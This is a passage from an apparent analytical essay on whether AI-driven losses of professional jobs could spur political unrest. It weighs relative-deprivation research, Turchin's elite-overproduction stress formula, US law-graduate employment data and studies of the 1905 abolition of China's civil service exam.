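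Some evidence linking lost rank to conflict comes from ethnic politics. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen cite research by Cederman, Wimmer and Min, who found that ethnic groups that had recently lost political power were overrepresented in civil conflicts, more so than groups that generally lacked it. But those groups had lost influence over the state, a much greater loss than a decline in a profession's prestige, and they already had a shared identity to organise around.

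The Californian pay cut is a closer parallel to what AI might do to professionals. In *More Than a Feeling*, Osborne, Smith and Huo (2012) surveyed 953 academics in early 2010. Those who felt more deprived were more willing to sign petitions, attend rallies and support a strike, but they were also more likely to consider leaving and to neglect their work. Anger accounted for the link with protest and fear for the link with leaving, so the same pay cut could lead one academic to protest and another to look for a new job. Because the survey took place at a single point in time, it can't establish that anger made people more willing to protest. Only 27 per cent of those invited responded, so it also can't establish how common such anger was.

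### Fear of a loss that has not happened yet

The strongest evidence on political violence is about expected losses. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen analysed a 2011–2013 survey of 51,587 people in 34 African countries. In their model, people who expected their living conditions to get much worse had a 5.7 per cent chance of having used force for a political cause in the past year, compared with 2.4 per cent for those who expected them to get much better. Neither a decline in living conditions over the previous year nor feeling worse off than other people made a clear difference.

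Taking part in violence might itself make people pessimistic, so the researchers also looked at people who had not used force but said they would if they had the chance. They made up 10.3 per cent of the most pessimistic respondents and 6.0 per cent of the most optimistic. Self-reports of violence are unreliable, and the survey covered whole populations, not professionals in particular.

Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen explain the result with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to take risks to avoid a loss but avoid risks when they stand to gain. Someone who fears losing a comfortable life may see rebellion as a way to keep it. But a person who has already lost it may have adjusted to having less, and would then see anything rebellion could bring as a gain and be more cautious. By the same reasoning, people who never got what they hoped for should also be cautious.

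If this is right, lawyers who fear losing their posts would be readier to take risks than graduates who never found one, so Turchin may be worrying about the wrong group. Fear of losing work is also more common than the loss itself. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, cites a poll in which 40 per cent of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28 per cent two years earlier. He expects rebellions on an unprecedented scale unless governments and companies handle the change properly. But the poll covers Americans in general, and people may be afraid without expecting their lives to get much worse.

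### What taking part would cost

Gurr originally treated political violence as a non-rational reaction to frustration. In *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr, 2011), he calls that a mistake and says that calculation runs through the whole process. A simple version of the calculation is that a person takes part if

*pB* + *S* > *E* + *rL*

Here *B* is what success would be worth to that person, and *p* is how much their own participation raises the chance of success. *S* is the value of taking part whatever the outcome, such as the satisfaction of standing with friends or venting anger. *E* is the earnings they give up, *L* is what they would lose if convicted of a crime, and *r* is the chance of conviction.

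Three hypothetical people are each deciding whether to give a quarter of their working year to a movement the government is trying to suppress. Each would face a 5 per cent risk of conviction.

- The employed lawyer earns $200,000. A conviction would cost her a licence worth $1.5 million in future earnings and use up $300,000 of savings and home equity.
- The laid-off lawyer has the same savings and home equity but makes only $20,000 a year from occasional work. He hopes to return to practice, so his licence is still worth $1 million.
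- The graduate never found a legal post and earns $32,000 in a café. She has no savings, and her remaining chance of a legal career is worth $100,000.

| | Earnings given up (*E*) | Loss if convicted (*L*) | Expected loss (5% of *L*) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed lawyer | $50,000 | $1,800,000 | $90,000 | $140,000 |
| Laid-off lawyer | $5,000 | $1,300,000 | $65,000 | $70,000 |
| Graduate | $8,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 |

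Protesting would cost the laid-off lawyer half as much as it would have before he lost his job, mostly because he has so little pay to give up. But he still has a house, savings and a licence, so it would cost him more than five times as much as it would cost the graduate. A pension he could forfeit would raise his cost further. The table leaves out the misery of prison, which might be much the same for all three.

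If the protest is legal and carries no risk of conviction, the laid-off lawyer instead has the lowest cost of taking part, at $5,000 compared with $8,000 for the graduate. The graduate's cost is lower once the risk of conviction rises above one in 400. A layoff could therefore lead experienced professionals to join lawful demonstrations but leave them very reluctant to join a revolution.

A professional licence gives people a reason to stay out of trouble only while it is worth keeping, so it also matters whether one lawyer loses a job or the whole profession declines. If AI cut the value of the laid-off lawyer's licence from $1 million to $200,000, his total cost of taking political action would fall from $70,000 to $30,000.

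### Why so few people join

So far the calculation has covered only the costs. Suppose success would be worth $1 million to each of the three, and one more participant raises the chance of success by one in a million. The expected gain from taking part, *pB*, is then $1. Even the graduate would do better to stay at home, since she would benefit from success whether or not she took part. The economist Mancur Olson described this collective-action problem in 1965. People who share an interest may fail to act on it because each can leave the work to the others.

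For ordinary participants, the decision to take part depends almost entirely on *S*. Anger and loyalty to friends who are already taking part can both raise it. But if a leader can raise the chance of success by one percentage point and expects an office worth $5 million under the new regime, the expected gain is $50,000. That is well above the graduate's cost, although few unemployed graduates could raise the chance of success that much.

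Education, contacts and money help a group overcome the problem. People with legal or administrative training can draft demands, run an organisation and defend members who are arrested. Contacts make it easier to learn who else is willing to act, and each person is safer in a crowd of 10,000 than in a crowd of ten. Money can pay full-time organisers or replace strikers' wages, so an employed lawyer can support a movement while she keeps working. Professional associations already have members, meetings and fees. However, schooling does not always lead people to protest. Campante and Chor link the two especially where education brings poor economic rewards.

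AI could reduce this advantage. Models can draft manifestos and membership forms as well as contracts, so groups with few graduates may come to need them less, though trust between members would be harder to replace.

### Common grievances and rare revolts

Most aggrieved people never rebel. By the model's estimate, about 94 per cent of even the most pessimistic respondents in the African survey would have stayed out of political violence. Critics of Gurr therefore argued that an explanation should begin with how people organise, as Charles Tilly did, or with social and political structures, as Theda Skocpol did.

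People can also have grievances without having lost anything. Gurr notes that protesters against globalisation were mainly young people in rich countries, who by objective measures benefited from it. Their case suggests that comfortable people can become activists without first losing income.

Gurr accepted much of the criticism. He agreed with Tilly that organisation is the immediate source of political action, but complained that Tilly had not carefully analysed how grievances and beliefs affect who organises. In Gurr's account, political action depends on discontent, on whether people believe action is justified and useful, and on how their capacity to act compares with the government's capacity to repress or redirect them. Later theorists, including Doug McAdam and Sidney Tarrow, stressed political openings, according to the encyclopedia entry *Relative Deprivation*. On this view, doubling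 the number of angry lawyers may change very little if they are unorganised and the government is united, but it could matter a great deal if the government is already splitting.

That reply explains why revolts are rare, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If a country with many ruined professionals stays calm, supporters of the theory can always say the professionals lacked capacity or an opening. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure capacity and openings before any unrest begins.

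## The elite overproduction model and its critics

Jack Goldstone, who studies revolutions, and Peter Turchin have tried to measure the causes of unrest years before it breaks out. They track hardship among ordinary people, competition within the elite and the weakness of the state. Their theory bears mainly on the claim that losses among the better-off cause revolutions, but they argue that trouble within the elite is most dangerous when ordinary people are also struggling and the government is short of money.

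### How early modern states broke down

Goldstone (2023), in *A review essay on End Times*, traces the theory to his own 1986 work on the English Revolution of the 1640s. By 1991 he had applied it to the French Revolution, the Ottoman crises of the seventeenth century, the fall of China's Ming dynasty, the European revolutions of 1848 and Japan's Meiji Revolution of 1868.

The process starts with population growth. When workers outnumber jobs, wages fall and people leave the land for the towns, where they can act together more easily. Many are in their twenties, when people are easily radicalised. Low wages enrich landowners and employers, so more commoners make enough money to join the elite, while established families have younger sons to place. The number of offices does not grow as fast as the number of people seeking them. Rival factions form, and their members protect their own wealth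 instead of paying the taxes the state needs.

In the elite overproduction model, the top becomes crowded after elites have done well for a period. The AI argument starts instead with machines taking work from professionals. But both lead to more aspirants for each position, which is what matters in the theory.

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes. Researchers can measure the pressure as it slowly builds, but nobody can predict the trigger, such as the Tunisian fruit vendor's self-immolation that set off the Arab Spring. Researchers can therefore use the theory to identify decades when the risk of revolution is high, but not the date one will start.

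### The stress formula

Goldstone proposed an index of political stress for England. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, kept its general logic but changed the formulas. In his version, political stress (Ψ, the Greek letter psi) is the product of three factors:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Factor | Formula | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1 ÷ *w*) × *U* × *A* | *w*: workers' pay divided by gross domestic product (GDP) per head; *U*: share of people living in cities; *A*: share aged 20 to 29 |
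| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1 ÷ *ε*) × *E* ÷ (*sN*) | *ε*: average elite income divided by GDP per head; *E*: number of elites; *sN*: number of government jobs |
| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (*Y* ÷ *G*) × *D* | *Y*: government debt; *G*: GDP; *D*: public distrust of the state |

The relative wage, *w*, measures whether workers' pay is keeping up with GDP per head. A worker who earns $40,000 in a country with GDP per head of $50,000 has a relative wage of 0.8. If GDP per head doubles and the worker's pay rises by half, the worker is richer, but the relative wage falls to 0.6 and mass potential rises by a third.

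Turchin assumes that the factors multiply. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who adopt his approach in *Political Stress*, call such a formula a good starting place for a phenomenon that has no fundamental theory yet. Multiplying the factors makes stress low whenever any one of them is close to zero. The United States before the Civil War is therefore an awkward case, because the government had no fiscal crisis. Turchin held the fiscal factor constant there, which is reasonable for tracking changes in stress over time but leaves open whether a state has to be short of money before it breaks down. The formula also has no term for ideology, although Goldstone thinks leadership, culture and competing ideologies matter in the run-up to a revolution.

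The elite factor has the weakest measurements behind it. Turchin took wages, city populations, ages and debt from published statistics and distrust from polls, but he calculated the number of elites from wages. In his model, low relative wages leave more money for employers and make it easier for commoners to rise, so the elite grows as a share of the population. Elites then divide among themselves whatever part of GDP does not go to workers:

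*ε* = (1 − *wλ*) ÷ *e*

Here *λ* is the share of the population that works, about half, and *e* is the elite's share of the population. If workers' pay is 40 per cent of GDP and 2 per cent of people are elites, average elite income is 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or 30 times GDP per head. If the elite doubles to 4 per cent, its average income halves. Twice as many people also compete for the same government jobs, so elite potential quadruples.

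A pay rise for workers has opposing effects in this model. If GDP stays the same and workers' pay rises by 10 per cent, their share of GDP goes from 40 to 44 per cent and mass potential falls by 9 per cent. But elites then have 56 per cent of GDP to divide instead of 60, which raises elite potential by 7 per cent. Stress falls by less than 3 per cent at first, then falls further in later years as higher wages slow the growth of the elite.

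In the model, elites roughly tripled as a share of the US population after 1980. Turchin compared this with the share of households worth more than $1 million in 1995 dollars, which rose from 2.9 per cent in 1983 to 6.3 per cent in 2007, while the share worth more than $5 million roughly quadrupled. He also noted that the number of candidates for the House of Representatives grew by 54 per cent between 2000 and 2010, although it fell by about a tenth in 2012. These figures are some evidence that there were more rich people and more competition for office, but they do not measure how many graduates failed to find a position.

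### Law graduates and AI

Turchin uses American law graduates as his example of what AI could do. In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are we overproducing elites and instability?*, he said the country was producing three times too many lawyers, and that AI able to do 45 per cent of their work would raise that to six times. If firms cut jobs in proportion to the work AI takes over, three lawyers for every job would become about five and a half (3 ÷ 0.55), so his figure is a little high. The calculation also assumes that cheaper legal services bring in no extra work.

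The source of the starting ratio of three to one is unclear. The number of lawyers per head rose by a factor of about 2.7 between 1970 and 2010, but demand for them may have risen as much. Recent law graduates' employment record looks much better than Turchin's ratio implies. Gray and Taylor (2026), in *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025*, report that 84.6 per cent of that year's law graduates whose status was known had jobs requiring admission to the bar, the highest share since the current classification began in 2001. The share was 64.4 per cent for the classes of 2012 and 2013. Among employed graduates, 6.7 per cent of the class of 2025 were looking for another job, compared with 24.6 per cent of the class of 2011.

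Starting salaries still form two clusters. Half of the reported salaries for the class of 2025 were between $60,000 and $100,000, and 21.5 per cent were $225,000, the going rate at the largest firms. In the 2020 figures Turchin used, about a quarter were near $190,000. The upper cluster now pays more but seems to include a smaller share of graduates, as Turchin told a reader of his essay on AI. The 21.5 per cent figure is probably too high, because salary reports from large firms are more complete than those from small ones.

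The overall median salary for new lawyers was $100,000, a record before adjusting for inflation, so the typical new lawyer earns considerably more than the median full-time worker. But many have large debts. Turchin mentions law-school debts of $160,000 or more, and someone who owes that much while earning the $75,000 typical of public-interest work could easily feel cheated.

Prospects for law graduates may be getting worse. The class of 2025 found 7.7 per cent fewer jobs than the previous class, and its employment rate held up mainly because it was 7 per cent smaller. Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer graduates, their first reduction since the class of 2014, and also cut the summer programmes from which they recruit. Gray and Taylor ask whether this is a correction after several exceptional years or the start of a structural change driven partly by generative AI. Some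 losses have other causes. Federal hiring of new graduates fell by 37 per cent after the government imposed a hiring freeze in January 2025.

Disappointment among law graduates was therefore probably greater in the early 2010s than in 2025. Larger classes will graduate in 2027 and 2028, so a fall in hiring then would be a better test of Turchin's fears.

Turchin's formula also handles law graduates poorly. Its elite factor compares the number of elites with the number of government jobs, so a law firm that stops hiring does not change that ratio. The lost pay can lower average elite income, which the formula also includes, but only if the money does not go to other elites. If a firm's partners keep what they used to pay junior lawyers, the average may not fall. To capture what Turchin describes, the formula would have to count aspirants separately and compare them with professional openings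 as well as public offices.

### When lower earners gain

If AI hurts the well-paid and helps people who earn less, elite potential rises while mass potential falls. If elite potential rises by 50 per cent, mass potential falls by 30 per cent and state fiscal distress stays the same, stress rises by only 5 per cent (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). If mass potential falls by 40 per cent instead, stress falls by 10 per cent (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9).

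Reducing mass potential by that much would require very large pay rises. The table shows how much the relative wage would have to rise if the age structure and the share of people in cities stayed the same. The last column shows stress calculated as the average of the first two factors, each starting at 1, instead of their product.

| Rise in relative wage | Change in mass potential | Change in elite potential | Stress if factors multiply | Stress if factors are averaged |
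|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | +50% | +50% | +25% |
| 10% | −9% | +50% | +36% | +20% |
| 43% | −30% | +50% | +5% | +10% |
| 50% | −33% | +50% | no change | +8% |
| 67% | −40% | +50% | −10% | +5% |

A modest improvement for lower earners would therefore offset only a small part of a large rise in elite potential. In the last row, whether stress rises or falls depends on the assumption that the factors multiply.

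For mass potential to fall, lower earners' pay also has to grow faster than GDP per head. If AI raised their pay by 10 per cent and GDP per head by 30 per cent, their relative wage would fall by about 15 per cent and mass potential would rise by 18 per cent. AI could then raise both mass and elite potential, even though every worker was better off.

The result also depends on who counts as elite. In the invented economy of 100 households described earlier, the care workers' pay rose by 10 per cent, the professionals' pay fell by 20 per cent and the capital owner's income grew by half. Average income rose by about 6 per cent, so the care workers' relative wage rose by less than 4 per cent. This lowers mass potential by about 3 per cent. If the professionals and the owner both count as elite, the elite's average income hardly changes relative to everyone else's, and stress falls by 1.5 per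 cent. If only the professionals count, stress rises by 28 per cent.

Turchin gives elites more weight when he describes the theory in words than he does in the formula. In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, Turchin and Korotayev (2020) call competition and conflict within the elite the most important driver of instability. They also say that reversing a fall in living standards does not end instability until elite overproduction is reversed too. If they are right, helping lower earners would do less to calm politics than the formula implies.

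### The 2010 forecast

In a 2010 note in *Nature*, Turchin predicted that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the next ten years. His prediction went against the trend in violent unrest, which had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, but his index for the United States had been rising since 1980.

Turchin and Korotayev later checked the forecast against a database of events up to 2018. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100). Both became about ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010. They also rose sharply in Britain, and unrest increased in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev concluded that the forecast had been accurate.

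The forecast was right about the direction of change when some prominent writers expected violence to keep declining. But it included no figure that would have counted as failure, and the person who made it helped to evaluate it. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were five times as common as riots, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s. The researchers did not use the database's counts of revolutions and major government crises, because these are rare or absent in mature Western democracies. Their result is therefore evidence about protest and rioting, but provides little evidence about whether a regime was close to falling.

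The forecast's success should make the theory more credible, but probably not by much. Suppose someone in 2010 gave the theory a 50 per cent chance of being right. They thought unrest had a 90 per cent chance of rising if the theory was right and, because unrest was already very low, a 40 per cent chance if it was wrong. After seeing unrest rise, they should give the theory about a 69 per cent chance (0.45 ÷ 0.65).

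That applies to the theory as a whole, but the elite factor in particular is harder to credit. Relative wages had fallen and government debt and distrust had risen, so an index without elites would also have risen. Turchin also believes in a separate cycle of political violence that peaks about every 50 years and was due to peak around 2020. And unrest rose in several countries at once, possibly because of a shared cause such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that countries today are too closely connected to be fully independent cases.

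Turchin's later statements of the forecast are stronger than the original. In *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s*, Turchin (2016) said his model showed political violence peaking in the 2020s. He told Grossmann in 2023 that he had predicted a major outbreak of political violence in the United States by 2020. In an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Cliodynamics of End Times* (2024), he said he had predicted a crisis. The riots of 2020 and the assault on the Capitol in January 2021, which happened after the data ended, came closer to matching these versions. Goldstone and Turchin had published a joint warning of rising political violence four months before the assault.

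A newer forecast could provide a better test. Peter Turchin's online archive, *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality*, lists a 2025 study in which he and Georg Orlandi project political stress in Japan up to 2050 under several policy scenarios. They plan to check the projections after ten years.

### Who counts as elite, and what counts as instability

Mounk argues that Turchin switches between two theories. In one, the elite is defined by income or wealth, and instability arises because too many people want to be rich. In the other, it is defined by rare positions such as elected office, and too many people compete for those. As mentioned earlier, Fukuyama makes much the same complaint about Turchin's flexible definition. According to a review in Compact, Turchin first defines modern elites as the richest tenth, then adds anyone with military, economic, bureaucratic or ideological power,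 a category that could include academics and online influencers.

Turchin has answered part of this objection. He told Grossmann that America's ruling class is a coalition of wealthy people and people with credentials, that there are too many of both, and that the surplus of wealthy people is the more serious problem. That explains why he writes about multimillionaires as well as law graduates, but it leaves open whom to count when calculating stress, and that choice can determine whether AI appears to raise or lower it.

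Mounk's complaint about vague outcomes is also strong. In Turchin's model, America has had two ages of instability, one from the 1850s to the 1910s and another from the 1970s to the present. Mounk asks whether the 1980s were less stable than the 1960s. Turchin and Korotayev's own counts suggest they were not, since unrest peaked in the late 1960s and then stayed low until 2010. Turchin could reply that his index measures pressure, which builds before unrest breaks out, but a delay of about 30 years makes the theory hard to test. Mounk also says that riots in the northern states peaked between about 1825 and 1835, when Turchin's index was near its lowest. The index fits the Civil War much better, since it rose steeply in the 1850s, before war broke out in 1861.

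Mounk goes too far when he suggests that the whole theory rests on little more than conjecture. He objects to vague variables such as social optimism, but that variable appears only in Turchin's diagram of the theory, not in the stress formula. Another reviewer looked at other indicators to check whether Turchin had picked only data that suited him. Turchin replied in *Why Theory Is Important* that the theory determines which variables he uses. That is a fair defence of using wages and debt, but a weaker one of using the elite figures, which depend on the model itself.

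In *On Testing Theories in History*, a reply to the historian Bret Devereaux, Turchin said that elite overproduction had done well in empirical tests. He and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in detail. Such a list can show that the theory fits many crises, but not how often elite overproduction leads to no crisis.

### American graduates and the missing counter-elite

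Mounk's argument about the United States rests mainly on how well its graduates are doing. Writing in about 2024, he put unemployment at 4.1 per cent overall, lower among all graduates and about 5 per cent among recent ones. He acknowledged a report that, a year after finishing, 52 per cent of graduates were in jobs that did not require their degree. But he cited a New York Federal Reserve analysis that found this kind of underemployment no more common than three decades earlier.

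His main claim still holds in late 2026, as there is no sign of mass unemployment among American graduates. Summer unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high compared with earlier years, and the record for new lawyers also supports his claim. He was right that trouble in some professions does not mean there are too few good jobs overall. Median household income has risen since he wrote, although that does not show how graduates have fared.

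He attributed weak hiring in technology and consulting to firms hiring too many people during the pandemic. That explanation looks less complete now, because the employment gap for young workers in occupations exposed to AI has kept widening. Some of the alternatives he suggested for disappointed graduates are also harder to find, at least for lawyers. He suggested non-profit work, but public-interest employers, many of them non-profits, hired 14 per cent fewer new law graduates in 2025. Business jobs made up their smallest share of law graduates' employment since the class of 1989.

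Mounk's last objection is that frustrated graduates were not the people who changed American politics. A historian who cannot get a professorship might resemble the activists of Occupy Wall Street or the 2020 protests, but has little in common with Steve Bannon or Kash Patel, prominent figures in Trump's movement. Most of Trump's new supporters were working-class voters who resented the elite.

In Turchin's account, a counter-elite can come from several groups. He told Grossmann that it has rich people who seek power or finance candidates at the top, and a much larger number of graduates below them. He noted that Yale Law School had trained both the left-wing prosecutor Chesa Boudin and the founder of the Oath Keepers, a far-right militia. Working-class anger also fits his theory, since he expects ambitious politicians to exploit it. He called most current challengers "dissident elites" rather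 than revolutionaries, because they mostly work through legal institutions.

This answers the objection that Trump's movement does not fit the theory, but it is a poor match for the AI argument, because a billionaire who wants to be president has not lost a well-paid job to AI. Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York in November 2025 is a closer match. Turchin attributed Mamdani's victory largely to graduates who earn barely enough to live on, but they expressed their discontent by voting.

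## Evidence on revolt when educated people's careers are blocked

The best-known test of whether losses among the better-off cause revolutions comes from China. In 1905 the Qing dynasty abolished the 1,300-year-old civil service exam, which had become the main way for commoners to enter the elite. Some parts of the country lost many more openings than others, and a revolution ended the dynasty six years later.

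The economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia studied the connection in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, first a manuscript (Bai and Jia, 2015) and then an article in *Econometrica* (Bai and Jia, 2016). By "elite" they mean officials and the much larger group of gentry, men who had passed at least the first exam. The gentry and their close relatives made up about 2 per cent of the population.

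### What the exam offered

The exams tested knowledge of the Confucian classics at three levels. The first was held in the capital of each prefecture, the unit below a province. Men who passed it were exempt from taxes and flogging, and could earn a living by managing local affairs, assisting officials or teaching. Passing the provincial exam qualified them for the lower ranks of government, and passing the national exam often led to high office.

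At least two million men registered for each round of the first exam, and about 30,000 passed, or 1.5 per cent. Men who failed could retake it as often as they liked, and there were two rounds every three years. If every attempt had the same 1.5 per cent chance, a man who tried ten times would have had a 14 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14).

Preparing for the exams took years and cost money. Bai and Jia cite an estimate that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to support a candidate, and that 30 to 40 per cent of households had that much. Clans also paid for promising boys from poor families. Candidates were therefore better off than most Chinese people, but they came from a much broader group than today's upper-middle earners. Between 40 and 60 per cent of successful candidates had neither a father nor a grandfather with a degree.

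Reformers blamed the exam for China's military defeats because it rewarded reciting the classics and did not test science or engineering. In January 1904 the court agreed to phase it out over ten years. After Japan's victory over Russia in 1905, which many attributed to Japanese schools, the court abolished the exam at once. The government then favoured people who had studied abroad, which few commoners could afford to do.

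### Comparing prefectures before and after 1905

The government limited how many candidates could pass the first exam in each prefecture. Each county received its own places, usually 8, 12, 15 or 20, and the prefecture received extra places for which candidates from its counties competed. Officials revised these quotas only once after 1724, following a civil war in the mid-nineteenth century, and did not adjust them as populations changed. A candidate's chances therefore depended partly on where he lived. The *Supplement to "Elite Recruitment and Political Stability"* (Bai and Jia, 2016) compares two prefectures of similar size. Qingzhou had 3.8 million people, 11 counties and 195 places, or 51 places per million people. Xuzhou had 4 million people but only 8 counties and 167 places, or 42 per million.

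Bai and Jia used membership lists, biographies and memoirs to trace 1,277 people who joined six revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. These people came from 151 of the 262 prefectures in the study. In an average year, about 16 per cent of prefectures had at least one new revolutionary.

The researchers then asked whether that figure rose more after the abolition in prefectures with more places per head. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between prefectures, such as a tradition of rebellion, because the difference would have existed both before and after 1905. They also allowed for different trends in each province and adjusted for population, area, city size, and access to the coast, major rivers and foreign trade.

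The table shows the estimated effect of having twice as many places per head. The figures for revolutionaries cover 1905 and 1906 together.

| Outcome | Average across prefectures | Effect of twice as many places per head |
|---|---|---|
| At least one new revolutionary in a year | 16% | +7 to 8 percentage points |
| The same, estimated with instruments (explained below) | 16% | about +17 points |
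| Number of new revolutionaries in a year | 0.7 | about +0.35 |
| Early uprising in 1911 | 16% | about +5 points |
| Boxer Rebellion, 1899–1901 | 10% | no clear effect |

The first three effects follow from estimates in the published supplement, and the last two from the manuscript. Doubling a prefecture's places made it about 50% more likely to produce a revolutionary after the abolition. The 1911 result is weaker evidence because it compares prefectures at a single point in time. But it comes from a map of uprisings in a Tokyo newspaper, so it provides a check on the membership lists.

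The Boxer Rebellion, a violent movement against foreigners and Christianity, served as a placebo test because most Boxers were landless peasants with no hope of passing the exam. If prefectures with large quotas had simply been more rebellious, they should have had more Boxer violence too, but they did not. Quotas also did not predict who joined revolutionary groups between 1901 and 1904.

Some other difference between these prefectures might have started to matter in 1905. Bai and Jia therefore used two instruments, factors that affected quotas but should not have affected revolution in any other way. One was the number of small rivers in a prefecture. Counties tended to form around small rivers and each county got its own exam places, which is why Qingzhou, with 21 small rivers, had more places than Xuzhou, with 18. The other was a short-lived rise or fall in a prefecture's exam success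 just before the government introduced quotas in the fifteenth century. The effect estimated with these instruments is about twice as large as in the simpler comparison. Bai and Jia suggest that the simpler comparison understates the effect because prefectures with large quotas also had political connections, which became more useful after the exam ended.

The evidence from timing is limited. The largest group, the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, was officially founded in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition. Three-quarters of the members who joined that year did so after 2 September, and quotas predicted membership only after that date, but the comparison includes just two earlier months. In the supplement's year-by-year estimates, the effect is clear in 1905, but the 1906 estimate loses statistical significance once all the adjustments are included.

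### Aspirants reacted more than the established elite

Bai and Jia considered four explanations, and their evidence counts against one of them, that the abolition showed the state was weakening. Tax revenues changed no differently in provinces with larger quotas than in those with smaller ones, and earlier signs of weakness, such as the defeat by Japan in 1895, had no similar effect.

The spread of revolutionary ideas through modern education seems to explain little of the effect of quotas. Prefectures that sent more students to Japan produced more revolutionaries, but the link was equally strong before and after 1905. Accounting for these students barely changed the effect of quotas.

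That leaves two groups who might have resented the exam's abolition: men already in the elite and men who still hoped to enter it. The number of places in the first exam explained who joined, but the number of top scholars and senior officials a prefecture had produced, which the researchers used to measure the existing elite's prospects, did not. Established families could also adapt by sending their sons abroad. The published article therefore concludes that the results fit best with harm to "would-be elites".

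The revolutionaries' ages are consistent with this. The median age in the Revolutionary Alliance was 24, about the average age of men who had passed the first exam. Bai and Jia also quote the revolutionary leader Hu Hanmin, who asked, "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?"

However, the study does not completely separate incumbents from aspirants. A larger quota gave outsiders a better chance, but it also created more junior gentry, who were both incumbents and aspirants and then lost their chance of passing the higher exams. The researchers also had no systematic information on which revolutionaries had sat or passed an exam.

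Their model explains why a lost opportunity could matter so much. In simplified form, a commoner joins if

*pλ*(*η*₁ − *η*₀)(*w*₁ − *w*₀) > *c*

Here *w*₁ − *w*₀ is the difference between elite and ordinary income, *η*₀ is the chance of entering the elite under the existing regime, and *η*₁ is the chance after a revolution. *p* is the share of other people taking part, *λ* measures how easily people can organise, and *c* is what a person loses by joining.

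Suppose candidates have a 14 per cent chance of entering the elite in one prefecture and a 7 per cent chance in another, and expect the same chances after a revolution. They have nothing to gain by rebelling. If abolishing the exam cuts the chance to 2 per cent in both places, they would expect a revolution to raise it by 12 percentage points in the first prefecture and 5 in the second. The prefecture that had offered more opportunity now has more potential rebels, although nobody's current income has changed.

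The model also predicts a stronger reaction where people can organise easily. Quotas did have a smaller effect in prefectures with several dialects, where coordination was probably harder.

Two other studies of Chinese exams support the idea that opportunity can calm politics. *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability* examines reforms under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) that made exam papers anonymous and stopped local officials from recommending candidates. More commoners succeeded, and unrest fell in the prefectures where powerful families had been most likely to corrupt the process. *Meritocracy as Authoritarian Cooptation* looks at the standardised civil service exam that China introduced around 2000. Only a small percentage of candidates pass, but the exam makes people more likely to believe they can rise.

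### What this implies for junior professionals

The Chinese case suggests that AI could cause political trouble even if established lawyers' pay doesn't fall. The loss of future careers mattered most in 1905, and the American payroll data show openings shrinking mainly for newcomers. Even people with a small chance of success may care about losing it. If law firms stopped hiring juniors, the people affected would include students who were never likely to become partners.

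The end of the Qing exams also differs from AI job losses in important ways. The Qing court closed a single national route into the elite in one day, so candidates knew what they had lost and whom to blame. AI affects careers gradually, through the decisions of thousands of employers, and a rejected applicant may not know whether AI was the reason. The exam also led to government office, whereas most careers exposed to AI are in private firms. American graduates can vote, and many can still find other well-paid work.

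Few of the disappointed candidates became revolutionaries. The 1,277 people in the data equal about 0.06 per cent of the two million men who registered for a single round of the exam. A small group can still matter if it is organised. However, comparing prefectures shows only that some reacted more than others, not whether the dynasty would have survived if it had kept the exam.

### How blocked gentry provoked protests by others

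The abolition also affected politics through the gentry who stayed at home. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911. The gentry collected extra taxes to pay for local public goods. Before 1905 they had a reason to do this honestly, because the state could bar corrupt gentry from competing for higher status. The abolition ended that competition and so removed the deterrent.

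Prefectures where the exam had offered better prospects had more anti-elite protests after it was abolished. Hao and colleagues use these protests as a sign that local government had deteriorated, not as a direct measure of corruption. If they are right, blocked careers caused unrest even where the elites affected did not rebel, because those elites became worse at governing and the people they governed protested against them.

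The 1905 reform gave some aspirants a reason to oppose the dynasty and villagers a reason to oppose the gentry. Both kinds of opposition could weaken the regime even if the two groups had no common aim, which complicates the idea of an alliance between frustrated professionals and the public.

Something similar could happen today, though there is no evidence of it yet. Junior auditors, lawyers and officials behave well partly because misconduct could keep them from being promoted. If AI removes the senior jobs they hope to reach, employers and regulators may need to supervise them more strictly to get the same standard of work.

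### Schooling without jobs and the Arab Spring

The Arab uprisings that began in December 2010 raise the question of what happens when a country educates more people but does not provide suitable jobs. In *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (2011), the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor report that average schooling among people aged 15 and over rose from 2.6 to 7.1 years in Egypt between 1980 and 2010, and from 3.2 to 7.3 years in Tunisia. Eight of the twenty countries where schooling increased most belonged to the Arab League.

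In their model, education gives people skills that are useful both at work and in politics, so the opportunity cost of protest is higher where the economy rewards those skills well. If a slump cuts wages by a quarter, a graduate who earned $200 a day gives up $50 less pay by protesting for a day, while a labourer who earned $80 gives up only $20 less. The slump should therefore increase the graduate's political activity more than the labourer's, especially in activities such as demonstrating, which take much more time than voting.

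In *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, Campante and Chor compared increases in schooling with unemployment between 2005 and 2009. Egypt, Tunisia, Yemen and Iran were above the world median on both measures, and all had mass protests. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates had low unemployment and avoided mass protests. They also had large oil and gas revenues, so low unemployment may not have been the only reason.

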